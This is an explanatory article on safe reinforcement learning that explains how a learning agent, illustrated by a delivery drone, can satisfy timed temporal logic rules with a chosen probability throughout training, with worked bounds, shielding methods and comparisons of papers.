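# Guaranteeing temporal logic constraints with a set probability while a reinforcement learning agent is still learning

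## What does a guarantee during learning promise?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Some trials end badly, and on a physical machine a failure in training can do as much harm as a failure in service. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning therefore study ways to limit failures while the agent is still learning. Some use temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order and timing of events, and aim to keep the probability of satisfying a rule above a chosen level in every attempt, including the first.

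*Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) uses a delivery drone as its example. The drone must collect a parcel, carry it to one of two delivery points and return to base, with 20 time steps for each leg, and then repeat the task. It can monitor the ground along the way, but it doesn't know at first which places are worth far more to monitor than others. The delivery is a constraint the drone has to satisfy while it tries to maximise its reward from monitoring. A detour to an unexplored corner may reveal a better place to monitor, but it may also make the parcel late.

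An episode is one run through the task and lasts 62 time steps. Training takes thousands of episodes, and the drone has parcels to deliver in every one. The designer's exact promise determines how many deliveries the drone may miss and at what stage of training.

### States, actions and random exploration

The usual model for such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward function and transition probabilities Δ(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The next state depends only on the current state and action. In the drone example, the states are the cells of an 8 × 8 grid, and the nine actions are the eight compass directions and staying put. Each action has its intended result with probability 0.9. Otherwise the drone stays where it is or drifts into another neighbouring cell. A few cells yield a reward of 1, one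 cell yields 10 and the rest yield nothing.

A policy assigns an action to every state. The best policy maximises the expected sum of rewards, with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 so that early rewards count for more than late ones. If the designer knew the transition probabilities and the rewards, a computer could work out this policy directly. In reinforcement learning the agent has to discover it. Q-learning, a common method, keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the algorithm corrects one entry:

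Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward just received, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and α is the learning rate. If α = 0.1 and every table entry starts at 0, the first move into the cell worth 10 raises the entry for that move from 0 to 1.

The table converges to the correct values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. So the agent usually takes the action with the highest entry but sometimes picks one at random. These random actions put the parcel at risk. In *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching*, Lin, Yüksel and colleagues (2024) began some of their experiments with a random choice 70 percent of the time and lowered the rate to almost zero as training went on.

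### Rules, automata and the clock

Temporal logic builds rules from simple statements that are true or false in each state, such as "the drone is at A". Linear temporal logic, the most widely used version, joins these statements with "and", "or" and "not" and with operators for time. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) lists "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" as the common time operators. The language can express "eventually visit A" but not "visit A within 10 minutes", because it has no clock. If an episode ends without a visit to A, "eventually visit A" can't be scored as broken, because the visit might still come later.

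Bounded temporal logic adds explicit deadlines, so that every rule is decided within a known number of steps. The drone's rule, in a dialect with the name time window temporal logic, is

[H¹P]^[0,20] · ( [H¹D₁]^[0,20] ∨ [H¹D₂]^[0,20] ) · [H¹Base]^[0,20]

H¹P means "stay at the pick-up point P for one time step", the superscript brackets give the time window, the dot means "and immediately after that", and ∨ means "or".

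An automaton for a rule is a finite machine that reads a run step by step and records how far the run has satisfied or broken the rule. For "visit A, then B", three automaton states are enough: nothing done yet, A visited, and both visited in the right order. The last is the accepting state, and a run satisfies the rule if it takes the automaton there.

Deadlines complicate the automaton. Suppose the rule is "between times 1 and 3, be at A for two consecutive steps". If the drone is at A at time 1 and a gust carries it out at time 2, too little time remains to satisfy the rule, and an automaton that encodes only successful runs has no transition to follow. Aksaray and colleagues mention two remedies. The automaton can record failure explicitly, or the designer can let the time windows stretch and shrink, so that the automaton can return to an earlier state when the drone loses progress. They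 choose flexible windows but require the whole task to fit within its original total time. Under their guarantee, a drone that collects its parcel at step 25 instead of step 20 therefore still complies if it makes up the five steps on later legs.

The drone's correct move depends on where it has been as well as where it is. Suppose the rule is "visit A, then B", and the drone hovers between A on its left and B on its right. It should go left if it has not yet been to A, and right if it has. No policy that assigns one action to each cell can do both. The product MDP solves this by using states that pair the agent's state with the automaton's state. On a grid of 64 cells with the three-state automaton above, it has 192 states. The drone moves between cells with the same probabilities as before, and the labels of the cells determine how the automaton's state changes. The drone satisfies the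 rule if it reaches any accepting state.

When a task has a deadline, the agent's choice of action also depends on the time left. A drone that has not yet been to A can explore if it has 50 steps left. If it is in the same cell with the same progress but has only just enough steps left, it has to fly straight to A. The time-product MDP therefore adds the step count to each state. In Aksaray and colleagues' delivery task, the product MDP has 154 states and the time-product MDP has 9,548, or 154 for each of the 62 steps.

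### Why a penalty gives no protection at the start

The simplest way to make a learner follow a rule is to subtract reward when it breaks the rule or add reward when it keeps it. With a large enough penalty, the policy that earns the most reward also complies. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, point out that this does not guarantee compliance early in learning, because the agent learns to comply only through trial and error.

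The reason lies in the update rule of Q-learning. At the start the table holds no information about violations, so the agent has no reason to avoid them until it has missed a delivery and a penalty has entered the table. Even then, a penalty at step 62 changes only the entry for the last move of the episode. The moves that caused the delay may lie 40 steps earlier, and the penalty takes many more episodes to reach them, many of which will also fail. When Aksaray and colleagues rewarded ordinary Q-learning only for completing the delivery task, the drone completed it in 35.8 percent of its training episodes.

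Choosing the size of the penalty is a separate difficulty. Sadigh and colleagues prove that if any policy can satisfy the rule with probability one, some combination of penalty and discount factor makes the optimal policy do so. Their theorem does not give these values, and it applies to the policy at the end of training.

### Five different promises

Papers on learning under temporal logic often claim a guarantee, and they mean different things by it.

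Some guarantees apply only to the final policy. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) gives an algorithm that counts visits to each state and treats a state as known once the count is high enough. Until all states are known, its policy is likely either to satisfy the formula or to reach a state that is still unknown. The algorithm stops after finitely many steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, for a δ chosen beforehand, the resulting policy's chance of satisfying the formula is close to the best achievable. Nothing limits violations before that point, and visits to unknown states make them more likely. The best achievable chance may also be low. In the paper's eight-state example, the optimal policy satisfies the formula from the first state with a probability of about 0.22.

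Compliance in the limit is weaker still, because it puts no bound on how the policy will behave if training stops after a finite number of episodes, however large. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proves that its learner, which doesn't estimate the transition probabilities, converges to a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result. Despite the title, its algorithm maximises the satisfaction probability only asymptotically.

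Aksaray and colleagues guarantee that in each episode, from the first to the last, the agent satisfies the rule with at least the required probability p. Any particular delivery can still fail, and K episodes may produce up to K(1 − p) failures on average. At p = 0.99, the guarantee allows an average of 4,000 failures in 400,000 episodes. Aksaray and colleagues trained their drone for that many episodes with p = 0.7, which allows an average of 120,000. If episodes are independent and each succeeds with probability exactly 0.99, at least one failure is more likely than not within 69 episodes. A designer who wants fewer than one expected failure in 400,000 episodes needs p above 0.9999975.

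In some settings, the guarantee can hold with certainty rather than with probability p. Yüksel and colleagues can require every run to satisfy the rule because they assume that disturbances to the agent's motion never exceed a known size. The drone on the grid has no such limit on its disturbances. Each of its moves fails with probability 0.1, so a long enough series of failures would make it miss any deadline.

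Lin and colleagues add a second probability, the confidence level. Before each episode, their agent chooses at random between a fallback policy, which aims only to satisfy the rule, and a policy that learns to collect reward. How often it may choose the reward-learning policy depends on how reliable the fallback policy is, which the method estimates as an interval from past episodes. At a confidence level of 99 percent, this interval contains the true reliability with a probability of about 0.99. If the interval is too high, the agent chooses the reward-learning policy too often, and the real chance of satisfying the rule can fall below p. Lin and colleagues state in a footnote that their theorem guarantees a probability of at least p only with high confidence, not in all cases. Raising the confidence level makes a wrong estimate less likely but does not change p.

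A bound on total violations limits their sum over all of training, without setting a separate limit for each episode. It comes from work on constrained MDPs, in which the agent must keep an expected cost below a threshold. The delivery rule fits this form if a failed episode has a cost of 1 and the threshold is 1 − p. An episode then counts as a violation if the agent's policy has a failure probability above 1 − p, even if the parcel arrives. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two ways of adding up violations. Suppose p is 0.9 and three successive policies fail with probability 0.3, 0 and 0. Their excesses over the threshold of 0.1 are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. The plain sum is zero because the negative excesses cancel the positive one. The sum of only the positive excesses is 0.2, and a bound on this sum is stronger.

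*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) presents an algorithm with the stronger kind of bound. For any fixed margin, the fraction of episodes that exceed the threshold by more than that margin shrinks to zero as training goes on. This bound is useful in a simulator, but it would not reassure the drone's owner, because the bad episodes can all come in the first weeks.

### From learning the rule to obeying it

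Requiring a set probability of satisfaction in each episode is fairly recent. In earlier work, the agent's task was to learn to satisfy the formula. Sadigh and colleagues took this approach in 2014, as did Fu and Topcu, and the 2019 papers by Bozkurt, Hasanbeig and their colleagues refined it. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) added time limits by using signal temporal logic, a language for rules about measured quantities such as speed or position. They found it hard to build an automaton for this logic, so they had each state record the last few steps of the run instead. One of their two algorithms maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, and the other maximises how strongly the run satisfies it. Both aim for a good policy once training is over.

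Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, first computed a permissive strategy, which encodes many or all of the ways to satisfy the specification whatever the environment does. They then let the agent learn, within those limits, which behavior earned the most reward. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, developed a related idea, a shield that limits the learner to actions judged safe enough in the current state. The shield works with any learning algorithm, but someone has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

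In 2021, Aksaray and colleagues added an adjustable probability together with explicit deadlines. As far as they knew, no earlier study had required a bounded temporal logic rule to hold with a chosen probability p throughout learning. Methods that maximise the chance of satisfying the rule don't let the user choose how much risk to accept. Setting p lets the user trade some reliability for reward.

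### The problem in formal terms

The problem starts from an MDP with unknown transition probabilities and unknown rewards, a labelling that gives the true statements in each state, a bounded rule φ that takes at most T steps to satisfy, and a required probability p. The task is to find the policy

π* = arg max E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

such that, for every episode j = 0, 1, 2, …,

Pr( oⱼ ⊨ φ(τⱼ) ) ≥ p and ‖φ(τⱼ)‖ ≤ T.

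Here, oⱼ is the sequence of labels the agent passes through in episode j, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The formula φ(τⱼ) is the rule with its windows stretched or shrunk by the amounts τⱼ, and ‖φ(τⱼ)‖ is the longest time this adjusted rule can take.

The condition on j makes the problem hard because it includes episode 0, when the agent has no experience. The bound must also hold from every starting point. In the drone example, an episode begins wherever the last one ended, with only the automaton and the clock reset, so it could start in any cell the drone might reach. In return, satisfying the constraint no longer depends on how far learning has progressed. As Aksaray and colleagues note, someone who ends training early gets a policy that collects less reward than it could but still satisfies the constraint with the required probability. An operator can also improve a working policy during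 a mission.

No method can meet this condition from complete ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about its surroundings cannot tell that an action is unsafe without trying it at least once, as *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* explains, so violations are unavoidable unless the designer assumes something more. Lin and colleagues write the extra assumption into the problem itself, and Aksaray and colleagues make the same one. For each state and action, the designer must know which next states are possible and which of them occur with probability at least 1 − ε. The number ε is the slip bound, an upper bound on the probability that an action does not have its intended result. (Many textbooks use the same letter for the rate of random exploration, which is a different quantity.)

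The slip bound ε can be rough. If test flights show only that the drone's moves succeed at least seven times in ten, the designer sets ε = 0.3, even if the true rate is nine in ten. But the assumption does not make every p attainable. A drone that slips often, starts far from the pick-up point and has few steps to spare may be unable to reach p = 0.99 even if it ignores the reward. Before training begins, the designer therefore has to calculate how reliably the drone could complete the task if it did nothing else.

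## How is the chance of satisfying the rule bounded before learning starts?

This calculation gives a lower bound on the drone's chance of success, provided the designer's assumptions are true. If the bound is at least the required probability p from every possible starting state, the drone can meet the requirement by following the fallback policy, which ignores reward. Any margin above p leaves room for exploration. If the bound is below p from some starting state, the designer has to extend the deadline, accept a lower p or learn more about the drone before its first flight.

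### Why the designer has to know something

Suppose an agent has n actions, of which exactly one is safe. Each of the others breaks the rule immediately, and the agent cannot tell the actions apart before trying them. There are n possible environments, one for each action that could be the safe one.

Let qᵢ be the probability that the agent tries action i first. The agent has not observed anything yet, so these probabilities are the same in all n environments. In the environment where action i is safe, the first choice is safe with probability qᵢ. Since q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ = 1, at least one qᵢ is 1/n or less, so no learner can guarantee a safe first choice with probability above 1/n in all n environments. An agent that chooses uniformly at random achieves exactly 1/n.

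For a drone with nine actions, the limit on the guaranteed chance of satisfying the rule is about 0.11. This limit applies to every learning algorithm, because the proof uses only the fact that probabilities add up to 1. Longer training doesn't raise it, because the guarantee covers the first episode. Even if an agent with n actions never repeats a mistake, it breaks the rule in (n − 1)/2 episodes on average over the n environments, because the safe action is equally likely to be anywhere in the order in which it tries actions. With nine actions, the average is four episodes.

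An agent can get some of the missing knowledge from a mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor a limited number of questions and cannot recover from a catastrophe. Each round has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over all rounds. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But the agent can ask less and less often if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes.

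*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a prior model broad enough to contain the true dynamics and precise enough to certify at least one safe policy. If the model excludes the true dynamics, the certificate may be false.

### Four levels of prior knowledge

An invented example helps compare the assumptions. When a drone tries to fly east, it reaches the next cell with probability 0.8, stays put with probability 0.12 and drifts back west with probability 0.08.

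The strongest assumption is a full safety model, which means the designer knows these three numbers and the corresponding numbers for every other move that can affect the rule, but not the rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) uses formal verification to compute the probabilities of critical decisions in the part of the MDP that matters for safety. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also assumes the safety dynamics are known, and limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. With a full model, the designer can calculate the best achievable chance of satisfying the rule exactly. But designers seldom have one, as *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) points out.

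Probability intervals require less knowledge than exact probabilities. The designer might know that a drone told to fly east succeeds with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, stays in place with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2, and moves west with a probability of at most 0.15. A Markov decision process (MDP) with such ranges is called an interval MDP. *Reinforcement Learning Under Probabilistic Spatio-Temporal Constraints with Time Windows* (Lin, Koochakzadeh and colleagues, 2023) assumes a lower and an upper bound for every transition. The bounds can come from knowledge of the machine or from measured frequencies, although intervals estimated from data are correct only with some confidence level. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe the problem as a game in which the agent chooses actions and an adversary chooses probabilities from the permitted sets. A policy is safe if it satisfies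 the rule with the required probability against every adversary.

The slip bound ε summarises the uncertainty in one number. If ε is 0.3, the flight east fails at most three times in ten, but the designer doesn't know how the failures divide between staying and drifting. A slip bound suits machines that usually do what the controller tells them. If an action has two equally likely results, neither has a probability as high as 0.7, so the designer can't count on the action for progress.

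A designer who has only the transition graph knows which next states are possible but not how likely each one is. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) start from this assumption in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and consider it much more realistic than assuming the exact probabilities are known. Before the first episode, however, the graph alone can't guarantee that the drone will satisfy the rule with a probability such as p = 0.9, unless the drone can succeed whatever the wind does, because the chance of drifting west might be 0.01 or 0.99. Brorholt and colleagues estimate the probabilities while the agent trains.

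*Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, 2018) assumes that the agent knows a lower bound on the smallest transition probability as well as the graph. Its rules have no deadline, so the agent can keep trying. If the agent can always get from any state to any other, this knowledge can be enough to satisfy the rule with probability one. A deadline limits the number of attempts, so a small chance per attempt gives a weak bound.

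Each of these assumptions gives an interval for the probability of each result, and the intervals differ in width. In a full model, the width is zero. A slip bound gives the range from 1 − ε to 1 for the likely result and from 0 to ε for every other result. A graph allows any probability above 0 for each possible result. A calculation that works for intervals therefore works under any of these assumptions, but a slip bound also allows a shorter calculation.

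### Counting slips

Aksaray and colleagues call a transition likely if its probability is at least 1 − ε. They define a state's distance to acceptance, d, as the smallest number of likely transitions that lead from it to an accepting state of the automaton. They compute these distances by working outwards from the accepting states. In every state, the fallback policy takes the action whose likely result has the smallest distance.

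Suppose a drone on a line of cells has 10 steps to satisfy the rule "visit A, then B". A is three cells ahead of the drone and B is five cells beyond A, so the drone starts at distance 8.

Each step under the fallback policy reduces the distance by one with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Aksaray and colleagues assume that any other result, a slip, raises the distance by at most one. If i of the k available steps are slips, the other k − i steps reduce the distance by one each. After k steps, the distance is at most

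d + i − (k − i) = d − k + 2i.

If this number is zero or less, which happens when i ≤ (k − d)/2, the drone has reached an accepting state along the way. Since i is a whole number, the drone still reaches an accepting state if it slips at most ⌊(k − d)/2⌋ times, where the brackets mean "round down". On the line, the limit is one slip.

If every step slipped with probability exactly ε, independently of the others, each particular sequence with i slips would have probability εⁱ(1 − ε)ᵏ⁻ⁱ. There are C(k, i) = k!/(i!(k − i)!) such sequences. Adding up the affordable numbers of slips gives the bound:

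Pr(success within k steps) ≥ Σ C(k, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, ⌊(k − d)/2⌋.

The real slip probability may differ from cell to cell. As long as it never exceeds ε, too many slips are no more likely than in this calculation, so the bound still holds. For the drone on the line with ε = 0.1, it is

0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.349 + 0.387 = 0.736.

A designer who requires p = 0.7 can begin training. One who requires p = 0.8 can't.

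The result is only as good as ε. If the drone really slips one time in five, the same sum becomes

0.8¹⁰ + 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ = 0.107 + 0.268 = 0.376.

A designer who wrongly sets ε to 0.1 would promise a chance of at least 0.7, but the drone's true chance is about 0.38 if every slip carries it back one cell. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply because its premise is false. A more cautious ε of 0.3 makes the premise true, but the bound is then only 0.149, which is too low to permit any training at p = 0.7.

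More time helps, though unevenly. For a drone at distance 8, the bound changes with the number of steps as follows.

| Steps available | Slips the drone can afford | Bound for ε = 0.1 | Bound for ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.430 | 0.168 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.387 | 0.134 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.736 | 0.376 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.697 | 0.322 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.889 | 0.558 |
| 14 | 3 | 0.956 | 0.698 |

The bound drops between 10 and 11 steps, although the drone's real chance of satisfying the rule can't, because a drone that has visited both places after 10 steps has still visited them after 11. The bound drops because the drone could also slip on the eleventh step, while the number of slips it can make and still visit both places doesn't increase. The designer can avoid this loss by taking the highest bound for any number of steps up to the deadline.

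One condition for using the formula is that a slip sets the robot back by at most one step. In their later paper on policy-switching, Lin and colleagues give the counterexample "eventually stay at A for 3 time steps". If the wind blows the robot out of A just before it finishes, the remaining distance to satisfying the rule can rise by 3. Aksaray and colleagues note that using the largest possible setback instead of one gives a similar but lower bound.

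The other condition is that every state has a path of likely transitions to acceptance. "Always stay in the zone" violates this condition, because a drone that has left the zone can no longer satisfy the rule. A fixed deadline for each leg of the delivery also violates it, because a drone that has missed the first deadline can no longer meet it. Flexible time windows avoid this problem for the delivery task, because the automaton can then always progress toward acceptance while time remains.

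### Working backwards from the deadline

In the 2023 paper, Lin and colleagues replace the formula with a calculation that works backwards through the time-product MDP. They give the automaton a trash state, which a run enters when it can no longer satisfy the rule and never leaves. At the last time step T, every run has either satisfied or broken the rule, so each state at time T gets the value f = 1 if it is accepting and f = 0 if it is trash.

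The calculation then moves to time T − 1, then to T − 2, and so on back to the start. For a state s and an action a, let s′₁, …, s′ₙ be the possible next states, whose values are already available. The unknown transition probabilities are Δ₁, …, Δₙ. The guaranteed value of the action is

κ(s, a) = min [ f(s′₁)Δ₁ + … + f(s′ₙ)Δₙ ],

where the minimum is over all probabilities that lie within their intervals and add up to 1. This is a small linear programme, the minimisation of a weighted sum under linear constraints. Its solution puts as much probability as the intervals allow on the next states with the lowest values. The value of the state is that of its best action:

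f(s) = max κ(s, a), over all actions a.

The fallback policy takes this action.

The proof that f is a valid lower bound also works backwards in time. At time T, the values are exact. Suppose f is a valid lower bound for all states at time t + 1. The drone's real chance of success from a state at time t is the average of its real chances from the next states, weighted by the true transition probabilities. Replacing each real chance with f can't raise this average. The true probabilities lie within the intervals, so they are among the candidates in the minimisation, and the minimum can't be higher than the average they give. So f is also a valid lower bound at time t, and the same step extends this to every earlier time.

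The values may still be lower than necessary, because the minimisation sets the transition probabilities separately for each time step and stage of the task. The same flight east from the same cell can therefore have one worst case at step 5 and another at step 6. The real drone's transition probabilities don't change in this way.

A deadline also makes the calculation finite, because a single pass of T steps is enough. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same worst-case step without a deadline, so its calculation has no final time to start from. Its algorithm assigns 1 to states from which success is almost sure and 0 to states from which failure is certain. It gives every other state a lower value of 0 and an upper value of 1, then updates these values repeatedly.

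### One step by hand

Suppose the drone flies east, with the intervals from the earlier example, and the backward pass has already assigned values to the next states: 0.95 for the cell to the east, 0.60 for the drone's current cell and 0.20 for the cell to the west.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a tutorial, describes a way to solve the linear programme by sorting. First, every next state receives its lower bound: 0.70 for east, 0.05 for staying and 0 for west. That leaves 0.25 to distribute. The state with the lowest value comes first, so west receives as much as its upper bound allows, which is 0.15. The remaining 0.10 goes to staying, which rises to 0.15 and is still below its upper bound of 0.2. Nothing is left for east. The guaranteed value of the action is

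0.70 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.665 + 0.090 + 0.030 = 0.785.

No other permitted choice gives a lower value, because moving probability from a worse state to a better one would raise the sum. If the drone could also hover and be certain to stay in its present cell, that action would have a value of 0.60. With these two actions, the state gets f = 0.785, and the fallback policy flies east.

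The same step shows how much each kind of knowledge is worth.

| What the designer knows | Worst case for east, stay, west | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 0.80, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.848 |
| Intervals | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.785 |
| Slip bound ε = 0.3 | 0.70, 0, 0.30 | 0.725 |
| Graph, with every probability at least 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.258 |
| Graph only | close to 0, 0, 1 | 0.200 |

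The intervals and the slip bound both allow the flight east to fail three times in ten, but the intervals give a higher value because they limit how often the most harmful kind of failure can happen. At p = 0.75, the designer could give a guarantee from this state with the intervals but not with the slip bound. Without even a graph, the designer would have to treat every state as a possible result of every action. Lin and colleagues represent this case by giving every transition an interval from 0 to 1. The recursion then gives 0 for every state from which the rule can still fail, which agrees with the impossibility argument.

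### Fixed deadlines and zones

The trash state removes the need for flexible windows. In the 2023 paper's experiments, a robot has to reach the pick-up point within 8 steps, then has 6 steps to reach a first delivery point, 6 to reach one of two others and 12 to return to base. Lin and colleagues count a late pick-up as a failure, and their bound applies to the deadlines as the designer wrote them. This guarantee is stricter than one that limits only the total time, but it may be attainable only for a smaller p, because every run that meets the separate deadlines also meets the total.

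The recursion also handles rules such as "always stay in the zone". The 2021 formula can't, because it only works if the drone can recover from every slip. In the recursion, a drone that leaves the zone enters the trash state, whose value is 0, and a drone that never enters that state succeeds.

Suppose the drone has to stay in a zone for 35 steps, and at each step a gust pushes it one cell outwards with a probability of at most 0.03. If the zone is a single cell, one gust breaks the rule, so the chance of satisfying it is at least 0.97³⁵ ≈ 0.344. If there is a second cell further in, the drone can wait there and fly back after each gust. Only two gusts in a row then carry it out, and the recursion gives a lower bound of 0.971. The limit on the gust probability is the same in both cases, so a calculation that used only that limit, and not where each gust leads, would miss the difference.

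### A formula for larger setbacks

In the policy-switching paper, Lin and colleagues extend slip counting to rules under which a slip can set the agent back by more than one step. Let δ be the largest possible setback. In the worst case, each step reduces the distance by 1 with probability 1 − ε and increases it by δ with probability ε.

After m steps with q slips, the distance has fallen by (m − q) − qδ. To have fallen by exactly x, it needs q = (m − x)/(1 + δ) slips. The probability of this is

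B(m, x) = C(m, q) ε^q (1 − ε)^(m−q)

if q is a whole number from 0 to m. Otherwise B(m, x) is zero. (The definition printed in the paper allows only positive numbers of slips, which would leave out the runs without a slip. The proof in its appendix needs them.)

The success probability is the sum of the probabilities of first reaching an accepting state after exactly 1, 2, 3 and so on up to k steps. Let A(m) be the probability that this first happens at step m. B(m, d) is too large for this purpose, because it includes sequences that reached distance zero earlier, moved away and returned. Subtracting them gives

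A(m) = B(m, d) − Σ B(m − m′, 0) A(m′), summed over m′ = 1, …, m − 1,

and the bound is A(1) + A(2) + … + A(k).

For the line with distance 8, ten steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1, the only possible arrival times are 8 and 10. A(8) is 0.9⁸ = 0.430, and A(10) is 0.387 − 0.077 = 0.310. The bound is 0.740, slightly above the older formula's 0.736, because it includes sequences with eight good steps followed by two slips. The older formula excludes these sequences because they contain two slips, even though the drone finishes before either slip occurs. The new bound never falls when the drone gets more time. With δ = 3, a drone that slips once needs at least 12 steps, so with ten steps the bound is only 0.430.

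Both formulas treat every slip as the worst possible one. Suppose a slip on the line only leaves the drone where it is. The drone can then slip twice in ten steps and still succeed, so its chance of success is at least 0.930. The recursion gives this value because it uses the actual next states. The formula still gives 0.740 because the smallest setback it allows is 1. Such milder slips are common on grids, where a drone blown sideways by the wind is often no further from its target.

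Lin and colleagues compare their formula with a version of the recursion that uses the slip bound instead of individual intervals. This version evaluates the distance-based fallback policy and doesn't search for the best action at each step. In the comparison, the robot must visit P within 8 steps and then D₁ within another 8, with 17 steps remaining. It has made no progress on the task in either starting state.

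| Starting cell | Bound from the formula | Bound from the recursion |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.814 | 0.988 |
| Base | 0.359 | 0.798 |

Both columns describe the same robot and the same policy. At p = 0.7, a designer using the formula would conclude that the robot can't start from the base, but the recursion shows that it can. At p = 0.9, the formula would also rule out a start from P.

The recursion takes longer to compute. Lin and colleagues measured the computing time of both methods, first increasing the number of subtasks with the total task time fixed, then increasing the total task time with the number of subtasks fixed. The smallest and largest cases of each series appear below. They don't give the unit of computing time, which is presumably seconds.

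| Total time of the task in steps | Pairs of product state and remaining time | Time for the formula | Time for the recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 7,936 | 0.103 | 7.68 |
| 62 | 23,808 | 0.103 | 35.35 |
| 32 | 8,192 | 0.016 | 8.71 |
| 92 | 23,552 | 0.253 | 32.57 |

Extra subtasks don't slow the formula down, because it depends only on the distance, the remaining time, ε and δ. The recursion solves a minimisation for almost every pair of product state and remaining time, so its computing time grows with the number of pairs. In these tests, the recursion took between about 75 and 550 times as long as the formula.

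For tasks of this size, the extra time matters little because the designer does the calculation only once, before training starts. The formula is more useful when the product MDP is too large for the recursion, or as a quick first check. If it gives at least p from every starting state, the fallback policy is reliable enough and the designer can skip the recursion.

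## Is it enough to check every step?

With a lower bound for every state, the designer can let the drone explore as long as the bound stays high enough. Before each move, a program checks how far each action could reduce the drone's chance of completing the delivery and removes those that could reduce it too far. The drone learns with the remaining actions. The 2021 algorithm for the delivery drone works this way, and so do many shields. But each check covers only the risk from the current state onwards, whereas the required probability p applies to the whole episode, which can contain many moves that each pass the check.

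### Deleting risky actions before training

The 2021 algorithm does all its checking before the first episode. It builds the time-product MDP, in which each state records the drone's cell, its progress on the delivery and the time. For every state where the delivery is still incomplete, the algorithm takes each action in turn and goes through four steps:

1. List every state the action could lead to, however unlikely.
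2. Pick the one with the greatest distance to acceptance.
3. Apply the slip-counting formula to that state, with one step fewer on the clock.
4. Delete the action if the result is below p, or if too little time would remain even without a slip.

The drone then uses Q-learning to choose among the remaining actions. If none remain, the fallback policy chooses the move. The drone updates its Q-table after every move, including those chosen by the fallback policy. Once it has completed the delivery, all actions are available until the episode ends.

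In a small example, a drone starts at position 8 on a line numbered 0 to 8 and has ten steps to reach 0. The action "forward" moves it one position closer to 0 with probability 0.9 and one position further away otherwise. The action "back" always moves it one position further away. At 8, a move away from 0 leaves the drone where it is. The designer requires p = 0.7 and knows that the slip bound is 0.1. The slip-counting formula gives 0.736 for the start, so training can begin.

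As long as the drone doesn't slip, the algorithm treats the states along its path as follows.

| Position | Steps left | Worst next state | Bound there | Surviving actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | Position 8, 9 steps left | 0.387 | None |
| 7 | 9 | Position 8, 8 steps left | 0.430 | None |
| 6 | 8 | Position 7, 7 steps left | 0.478 | None |
| 5 | 7 | Position 6, 6 steps left | 0.531 | None |
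| 4 | 6 | Position 5, 5 steps left | 0.590 | None |
| 3 | 5 | Position 4, 4 steps left | 0.656 | None |
| 2 | 4 | Position 3, 3 steps left | 0.729 | Both |
| 1 | 3 | Position 2, 2 steps left | 0.810 | Both |

The fallback policy flies the drone forward from position 8 to position 2, where the drone gets its first free choice. If the drone slips on the way, it gets no free choice before it reaches 0. Right after a first slip at position 8, the drone is still at 8 with nine steps left, and the worst next state has a bound of only 0.430. In every other state that follows a slip, the worst next state is more positions away from 0 than there are steps left.

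On this line, the algorithm always keeps both actions or removes both, because a failed "forward" ends in the same place as "back" and the algorithm doesn't account for how likely each result is. The same thing happens in the 2021 simulation of the delivery drone, where each of the nine actions can end in any cell within one step. The worst next state is therefore the same for all nine, so the algorithm either allows all of them or switches to the fallback policy.

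### Scoring actions by risk

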